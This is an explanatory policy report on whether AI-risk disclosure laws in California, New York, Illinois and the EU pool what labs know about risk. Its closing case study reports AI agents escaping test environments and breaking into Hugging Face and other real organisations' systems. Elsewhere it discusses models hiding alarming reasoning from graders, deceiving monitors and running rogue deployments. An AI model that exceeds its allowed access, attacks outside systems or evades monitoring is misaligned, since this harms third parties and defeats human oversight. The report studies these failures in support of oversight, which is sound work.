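# Would mandatory disclosure by AI developers pool what is known about AI risk?

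## What each AI developer knows about risk, and what pooling would add

Frontier developers, also called labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each lab tests its models, monitors them in use and plans for what it expects the next ones to do, so it knows things about the dangers of AI that its rivals and most governments do not. California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to report some of what they know, and one hope behind such laws is that the combined reports will give a better understanding of the risks than any single lab has.

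Pooling means combining what several parties know so that each can act on more than it knew alone. A law can force companies to publish or report information, but whether that pools their knowledge depends on what they know to begin with.

### Evaluations, incidents and forecasts

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run by its developer or an outside body. The developer's staff see the full results. The public sees the developer's write-up, and occasionally the developer shows more to an outsider it has chosen. In its February 2026 risk report, for instance, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read that argument alongside material Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D”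 section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but METR could check more of the reasoning behind it than most readers could.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss could have become an incident but did not. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the same near miss, a mistake in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores a model's work and the model learns from the scores. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read this "chain of thought" for warning signs. Graders should not have access to it, because a model that loses points for an alarming thought may learn to omit such thoughts without behaving any better. Both companies mistakenly gave some graders access to it.

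OpenAI described its cases as "failures worth reporting and learning from". It found no clear loss in how well people can monitor the models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Outsiders know this because the companies chose to publish it. Still, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account was the scale of the training, which the company left out as commercially sensitive.

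A capability forecast is a developer's prediction of what its models will be able to do, and when. Labs can base one on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Labs had mostly kept these figures private, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. *Perplexity and Intelligence* forecast that further transformative capabilities should arrive between 0.70 and 0.68.

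Outsiders used the numbers within two days. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the disclosure as rare evidence from inside a closed lab that pretraining was still yielding gains. A commenter on the forum LessWrong was less impressed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the jump fits what people already knew: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the gains from two years of research arrived at once in a model from about March 2026. If that is right, the disclosure mostly confirmed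 a good guess, which is useful, but less so than the steep line on the chart suggests.

Anthropic answered on December 4 by sharing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote, "Labs rarely share this kind of data." The curve ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company has not released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scores well above the best one Anthropic sells. A government that followed only public releases would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models were.

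### Disclosure, reporting and sharing

Information can leave a lab in several ways, which serve different purposes. Public disclosure is publication that anyone can read, including rivals. This openness is both an advantage and a drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Confidential reporting sends information to a government body that does not publish it in full. Voluntary sharing is an exchange between companies, or with government, that no law requires. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to such an exchange in March 2025.

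Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains why reporting and sharing, which people tend to conflate, should be kept distinct. Reporting starts when an event meets a definition, and it usually runs one way, from company to authority. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and can cover dangers that have not yet produced an event. A reporting duty therefore does not pool knowledge by itself, because other labs learn what the authority has been told only if somebody passes it on.

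*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses, as well as actual harms, to government, other developers and independent experts. The Forum would leave many near misses to voluntary reporting, arguing that a broad duty buries serious reports under trivial ones and makes companies warier of volunteering anything. Its members are the companies that would bear the duty, which is reason for some suspicion, but the concern about trivial reports is fair. The problem with voluntary reporting is that each company chooses which near misses to disclose.

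Kolt and colleagues also proposed that labs disclose details of how they train their models only to government, since these are commercially sensitive, but disclose risks, harms and safeguards to other developers and experts too. They admitted that the two categories overlap heavily. The grading mistake belongs to both, because the scale of the training is a trade secret that outsiders need to know to judge how much damage the mistake could have done.

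AI developers have so far come closest to pooling what they know about risk by sharing it with a trusted outsider, METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

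The terms were generous to the companies. Any of them could drop out silently until it had approved the use of its information. Each could redact what concerned it, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. So METR saw internal information from four labs, but the labs did not see one another's.

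### Why no price sums up risk

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge it needs is scattered and hard to gather. If one mind had all the facts, Hayek wrote, running an economy would be a problem of pure logic. But the facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge", and many of them concern passing local circumstances. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. Hayek would therefore leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

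That person still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and prices provide that information. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes somewhere, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of users economise or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know what happened, but the higher price gives them all the information they need for their own choice.

Knowledge about AI risk is scattered in much the same way. An engineer knows which training run had the faulty grader and what input the grader received, but a yearly count of "safety events" would omit those details. Hayek's remedy, the price system, does not carry over, because nobody trades in the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. A developer's share price or insurance premium reflects losses to its shareholders or its insurer, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall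 on other people.

Even a perfect price for risk would convey too little information. The tin user can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause, but a safety engineer who learned only that risk had gone up at a rival, and not why, would have nothing to fix.

Hayek conceded that scientific knowledge, which takes the form of general rules, might be safest with a body of well-chosen experts, if one could solve the problem of choosing them. Evaluation methods look much like that kind of knowledge, while the details of an incident look more like knowing which steamer is half-empty. A central office might therefore handle evaluation methods well and incident details badly, even if companies reported both in full.

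### What pooling could gain

Pooling would help labs learn of rare failures sooner. Suppose a certain failure has a 10% chance of occurring at any given lab each year. A lab on its own would wait ten years on average to see it. If five labs share everything they know and the failures occur independently, the chance that none of them sees it in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the other 41% of years, at least one lab sees the failure and all five can know about it. The average wait drops to about two and a half years.

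Pooling also makes a record without failures more informative. With the same 10% annual risk, a single lab would go three years without the failure 73% of the time, so such a record is weak evidence that its risk is lower. Five labs would all go three years without it only 21% of the time.

These sums depend heavily on the assumption that failures at different labs are independent. If the failure hit every lab in the same year, perhaps because all of them had just adopted the same flawed technique, five labs would see it no more often than one. Pooling helps most with a failure that has the same cause everywhere but that labs discover at different times, so that the first can warn the rest. The grading mistake seems to be one. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, an audit of 100 random samples of what the graders received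 would probably have caught it at Anthropic. Any other lab could run the same audit once it knew to look.

Estimates work differently. Say that *n* labs each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a type of safeguard fails. Each estimate has error variance *s*² (the average of the squared error), and the errors of any two labs have correlation *r*. Adding the estimates up gives *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Taking the average divides that total by *n*², so the error variance of the average is

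*s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

With five labs and *s*² = 1, the variance is 0.2 when the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and 0.6 when *r* = 0.5. The typical error, its square root, falls from 1 to 0.45 in the first case but only to 0.77 in the second. When errors are correlated, the variance approaches *rs*², here 0.5, as *n* grows, so a hundred such labs give a less precise combined estimate than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on their combined precision tends to be "remarkably low".

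The 0.5 is only an illustration, but labs' errors could easily be correlated. If all five labs use the same test and it overlooks a danger, they all miss it, and averaging their results won't reveal it. Labs that use the same methods therefore gain less from pooling. A regulator who makes every lab run an identical test gets results that are easy to compare, but learns less from combining them.

The formula also works only if the labs are estimating the same thing in the same units, and the two published loss curves do not meet that condition. Kaplan cautioned that each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. An average of OpenAI's 0.76 and a figure from Anthropic would therefore be meaningless.

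### From a lab's files to a decision

All these sums are for information that has already been produced and received. In practice, someone has to produce the information, the lab has to report it, it has to reach a person who can use it, and that person has to act on it.

Disclosure can pool only what developers have found out. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found its grading mistakes because it had built a system to detect them and ran it over past training runs. A lab that never looks for its failures can comply fully with a disclosure rule and have nothing to report. If each of the five labs above notices only half of its failures, the share of years in which at least one lab notices a failure falls from 41% to 23%.

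More information is lost in reporting. Suppose each of the five labs notices all its own failures but reports only half of them to the others. A given lab then learns of the failure in 27% of years, compared with 10% if the labs share nothing and 41% if they share everything.

The report must also reach someone who can use it. Kolt and colleagues wrote that a government recipient needs the security to protect what it receives, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. An agency without the technical skill will file the report without acting on it, and an agency may be right to refuse a report it can't keep secure. Other labs may be best able to use the information, but a confidential report reaches them only if the agency is willing and allowed to pass on a usable version.

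Acting on the information is a further step. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mandate to report does not create the capacity to respond, and says governments should build the two together. If each of the four steps lets three quarters of the useful information through, less than a third of it ends up changing what anyone does. A disclosure law mainly affects reporting. Even full compliance changes very little if a lab never ran the test or the agency has nobody who can interpret the result.

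## What developers must disclose, and who may read it

A disclosure law can pool only the information it requires companies to disclose, and only among the people it allows to read it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is the only American state law of its kind in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after negotiating changes with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, but its rules on safety frameworks and outside audits do not take effect until 2028.

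New York is already preparing for the RAISE Act. Developers have been able to register since November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The European Union started earlier, with duties under its AI Act that have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026. For models that were on the European market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

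The three state laws share most of their wording. A company is a frontier developer once it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Only large developers must publish safety frameworks or submit summaries of internal risk. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois cover only large developers, so a smaller one can't be fined under them for failing to report. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that only just counts as large, a $1 million fine would be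 about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### What anyone can read

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

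A framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the management of risk from internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rival can read how the company intends to make decisions, but the framework need not include any test results.

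New York requires slightly more than California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter if New York's office enforces it, though a company that already has a framework for California will presumably try to use the same one.

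Test results appear in a separate transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A small frontier developer has to include only basic product information: the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework.

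The three laws require developers to summarise test results, but none prescribes which tests to run, how to score them or how much of the results to publish. The system cards that large labs already publish with their models can satisfy the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make them easier to compare, but only if the companies had measured the same things.

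Developers also do not have to publish a transparency report on a model until they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it. These provisions did not yet require Anthropic to publish anything about the three unreleased models it showed on its loss curve in December 2026. Giving METR access to the labs' internal models would not have required a report either.

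Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. The disclosure rules do not require them to send the original to the agency. Readers have some reason to trust the unredacted text, because developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

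The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will add another reader from 2028, the independent auditor. A large developer must hire one every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, but the company may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove documents.

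The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive only the redacted audit report, and the redactions still apply if they request access. Yet the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected them to receive some. Under the Act as written, a private auditor will usually know more than the regulator. An auditor with several labs as clients might notice that two of them have the same weakness, but its confidentiality terms would probably stop it from telling either lab.

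### What counts as an incident

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
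4. deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that every category of reportable incident except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign government steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft by itself is not reportable in any of the three states. Loss of control without an injury is not reportable either, unless it also meets every part of the deception test. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which they thought the laws arguably did not cover.

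The grading mistake at OpenAI and Anthropic falls outside the definition too, because it injured nobody and came from the training setup rather than from a model's deception. The high threshold spares agencies trivial reports, but it also excludes this near miss, which other labs could learn from.

### What an incident report contains

SB 53 asks for four things in an incident report:

1. the date of the incident;
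2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York and Illinois have copied the list. A developer could comply by writing one paragraph, and need not explain the cause, how it discovered the problem, which safeguards failed or what it has changed since. If it learns more, it may file an amended report but does not have to.

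New York may go further by regulation. The RAISE Act allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information" and plans for sharing information. SB 53 contains no comparable general power to add to what developers must disclose. If New York uses its power, it will probably receive the most detailed incident reports in the United States.

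The deadlines for reporting an incident differ more than the required contents of the report. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident to notify its Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it finishes its investigation. Illinois requires developers to send the report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general.

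If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to warn an appropriate authority, which might be the police, within 24 hours. In New York the developer must still send its ordinary report within 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The warning helps people in immediate danger, but it is less useful for pooling knowledge about AI risk, since the police have no particular reason to tell other AI developers what went wrong.

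### Who may see the reports

Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, so journalists and rival developers cannot get them that way. The agencies can share them with other parts of government. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may forward a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies" after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. It is unclear whether "appropriate state agencies" in California's rule includes agencies in other states.

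New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The Act does not define that phrase, so it could be broad. In deciding, the office may consider the need to coordinate with "other entities", which could include companies, but the reports still go to government bodies. None of the three laws sets up a channel for an agency to give one developer's report to another developer.

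A rival therefore learns only what the agency publishes or the affected company volunteers. California's first annual report on incidents is due from January 1, 2027, New York's from January 1, 2028, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. Each report goes to the state's governor and legislature, with incident information anonymised and aggregated and trade secrets removed. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in that state's summary for almost two years, and other labs could make the same mistake several times in the meantime.

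Anonymity also removes more useful detail in a small industry. If only five or so companies could have had a certain kind of accident, a detailed description may reveal which one did, and the agency will be tempted to make the account vague. New York and Illinois do allow their agencies to include other information relevant to the safety of frontier models. An agency could use that clause to publish the technical lesson of an incident without identifying the company.

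### Summaries of internal use

Companies usually run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. All three states therefore require large developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to the new schedule.

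The requirement covers assessments that the company has made, and none of the laws sets a minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that this sort of rule can encourage a company to assess less. A company could not easily stop altogether, because it must publish a framework describing how it assesses internal risk and then follow it. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides how thorough the assessments are.

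These internal-use summaries are in some ways the most valuable documents the states will receive, but in California and Illinois they are the hardest to pass on. Both states give access only to staff with "a specific need to know". Each also lists the documents its officials may send to the rest of government, and neither list includes the summaries. California's list covers incident reports and reports from employees, while Illinois's covers only incident reports.

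So if a summary showed that a lab's unreleased model had begun to evade its monitoring, but this was not a critical safety incident, California's office would have no express authority to send the summary to the federal government. The law doesn't flatly forbid sending it, but a cautious official would probably conclude from the need-to-know rule and the missing authority that it isn't allowed. Arnold and Llerena find these limits confusing, because states often lack the expertise and authority to deal with national-security risks themselves.

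New York, by contrast, lets its AI office send internal-use summaries and incident reports to other governmental entities, and whatever it sends stays exempt from New York's public-records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel between states. This suits New York in particular because its AI office is part of a financial regulator.

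For now, New York could send a summary to California, but California has no clear power to send one back. This may not matter much, because the big developers will probably give both states the same document. Sharing would do more for federal agencies and for the many states that have no disclosure law and receive nothing.

Employees can also disclose some of this information. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore give federal authorities information directly that the California agency may feel unable to forward. The protection does not cover telling a rival lab, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

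### What Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider, usually the developer, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

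The Act leaves the details to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, is still bound by the Act's duties and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, normally by the time a model reaches the European market, a full model report. The report contains the evaluation results, the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also covers changes in the risk landscape, such as newly found scaling laws that suggest ways to make models more capable. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials should therefore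 see far more of a lab's evidence than Californian officials do, while rival labs see about as much as they would under SB 53.

The European definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Code sets the following deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

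- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Under the Code, a company should report the theft of its model within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The report also has to be much fuller than the American one. It sets out the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. It should also mention related patterns from the company's monitoring, which may include near misses. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These reports would be useful to engineers at other labs if the AI Office could share them.

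Article 78 of the EU AI Act generally requires the Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets and other confidential information to themselves, though they can exchange information with one another. Article 78(5) also lets them share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and if the two sides already have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

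Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States. EU officials could send American officials a report on an American company that California would hesitate to share. But the provision only permits this sharing, and somebody has to negotiate the arrangement. It is also unclear which American agency EU officials would deal with, because Congress has not put one in charge of frontier AI.

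### The federal position

No general federal statute requires AI developers to disclose what they know about risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to reporting requirements for companies that trained the largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In October 2026 a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure, though no general disclosure law required it.

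The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have incident practices that companies may adopt voluntarily. Under CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), for example, a company can report an AI-related incident or vulnerability and mark how widely others may circulate it. If the company agrees, the information can reach its competitors, a route that the state laws lack.

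The bills before Congress would change this in different ways. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make developers of the most advanced systems join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to supply material on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. The federal government would then have far deeper access than any state, but rival developers would gain nothing directly.

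Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough". The wording matters because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could end the existing state reports before anything better replaced them.

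Each state would also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, if the state decides that the federal standard is at least roughly equivalent. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California and Illinois do not require copies, so they could miss individual incidents unless the federal authorities shared the reports.

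*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus among state and international approaches and identifies their core elements as inspiration for a possible federal bill. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have the same priorities. But the consensus is about adopting and publishing safety frameworks, which are the easiest documents to agree on and contain the least information that other labs don't already have.

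### Forecasts, and who can read what

None of the three state laws requires developers to forecast capabilities. A framework must set out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, but the developer need not predict when it will build such a model. An internal-use summary might include a prediction if the underlying assessment did, but the prediction would be confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves by choice.

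The nearest federal attempt came in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports covering large training runs planned for the following six months. The department never finalised the rule. A training plan is also not a prediction of what the model will be able to do.

The European Code comes closest to requiring a forecast. In its framework, each signatory divides systemic risk into tiers, usually by capability, and must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may also use forecasts made jointly with other developers, so the Code allows companies to pool what they know when they make these estimates. But each company defines its own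 tiers, so two companies' estimates may refer to different capabilities. The published summary of the framework can also omit commercially sensitive details.

The table shows what each reader must be given under the rules. The duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect, and the European entries apply to companies that follow the Code.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
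| Evaluations | Summaries of risk assessments and results when a large developer releases a model, with redactions; in Europe, summaries only where necessary | States: the public summaries, plus confidential summaries of internal-use assessments. EU: the full model report | The public version only |
| Incidents | States: anonymised, aggregated information once a year. EU: no routine publication of individual reports | States: a short report of each critical safety incident. EU: a detailed report of each serious incident, with a root-cause analysis | The public version only |
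| Capability forecasts | States: nothing. EU: possibly part of a published framework summary | States: nothing specific. EU: estimated dates for reaching the next risk tier | The public version, if there is one |

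## What other developers learned from the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Other developers still heard about it within days, and Anthropic later found similar incidents of its own. The breach therefore gives some idea of what other developers learn about an incident, and what they miss, when the law does not require a report.

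### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach. On July 16 it reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of its production infrastructure. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this on July 21.

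It isn't clear how much Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI to work this out. OpenAI's announcement (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. About two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it had not connected its evaluation with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed during its own investigation. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd and Hugging Face's staff could tell them what it was. In that case, OpenAI needed another company's information to understand its own incident.

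OpenAI disclosed the events in roughly reverse order. Its July announcement and updates covered the breach itself but no earlier warnings. In early August, OpenAI revealed that its agents had earlier compromised one of its own systems. It thought it had fixed the problem by July 6, but the agents resumed two days later. OpenAI did not disclose the first warning until it published a technical report on August 26. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explained, a security tool had flagged suspicious agent activity on June 27, and the on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. That decision may be the most useful fact in the affair for other labs, because their own on-call staff could easily make the same one. Other labs learned of it five weeks after they learned that OpenAI was responsible.

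OpenAI also notified EU authorities. Its public post doesn't mention them or California. The California officials' conclusion is unsurprising, because the state's definition usually requires a lot of harm.

OpenAI made its public announcement the day after finding the evidence, faster than the 72 hours New York and Illinois will allow for a confidential report. But it had little choice, because Hugging Face had already gone public and was reconstructing the attack, and might well have traced the agents to OpenAI by itself.

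### The review at Anthropic

Anthropic says it began its own review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, says the company began the review "in response to this incident". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) repeated that OpenAI's disclosure had "prompted our investigation".

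Anthropic began reading transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by July 24. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test involving Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

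The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without noticing it. It found the evidence three days after a competitor admitted to a similar failure.

Routine spot checks would almost certainly have missed the three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 100 of those runs at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of picking one of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. A small audit would probably have caught the grading mistake, however. Anthropic now knew what to search for, which a lab needs to know to find something as rare as the July incidents.

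Anthropic needed very little information to start its review. It began after OpenAI's first short announcement, once it knew that another lab's agents had got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Hugging Face's 23-page report on the breach came out later, in late July, alongside seven bullet points from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) contrasted the two publications.

The details OpenAI published about its incident helped Anthropic reach a finding that other labs can use. By the end of August, Anthropic had built simulated scenarios based partly on the incident, and it thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. Its researchers then trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated, or could have. In the simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated outside systems, and Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved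 less. Anthropic concluded that a lot of cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm to complete a task, though it did not think this was the only cause of the incidents.

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to strengthen the barrier around its test environments. Until then, it had relied mostly on configuring each environment correctly. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These include blocking internet access by default, checking the isolation before each evaluation, telling the model explicitly what is off limits and monitoring it live. An evaluator that works for several labs could use the same practices in its tests for the other labs.

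### First accounts and later corrections

Anthropic misidentified the evaluation involved in the breach. Its July 30 post said it had audited two sets of tests with particular care because OpenAI's incident had occurred during an evaluation called CyberGym, but OpenAI had named a different one, ExploitGym. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) describes the likely source of the confusion. An unknown third party had set up an outside testing tool and labelled it CyberGym, as Hugging Face clarified in a correction on July 30. The error probably did Anthropic little harm, because its review covered many other runs, but a smaller lab with time for only one audit might have checked the wrong test.

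Anthropic also had to revise its account. On July 30 it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup rather than in the models' dispositions. On August 31 it still blamed the setup, but it also named two alignment problems. The models had used motivated reasoning to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and they had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A lab that read only the July 30 post might have checked its network settings without checking its models for these problems.

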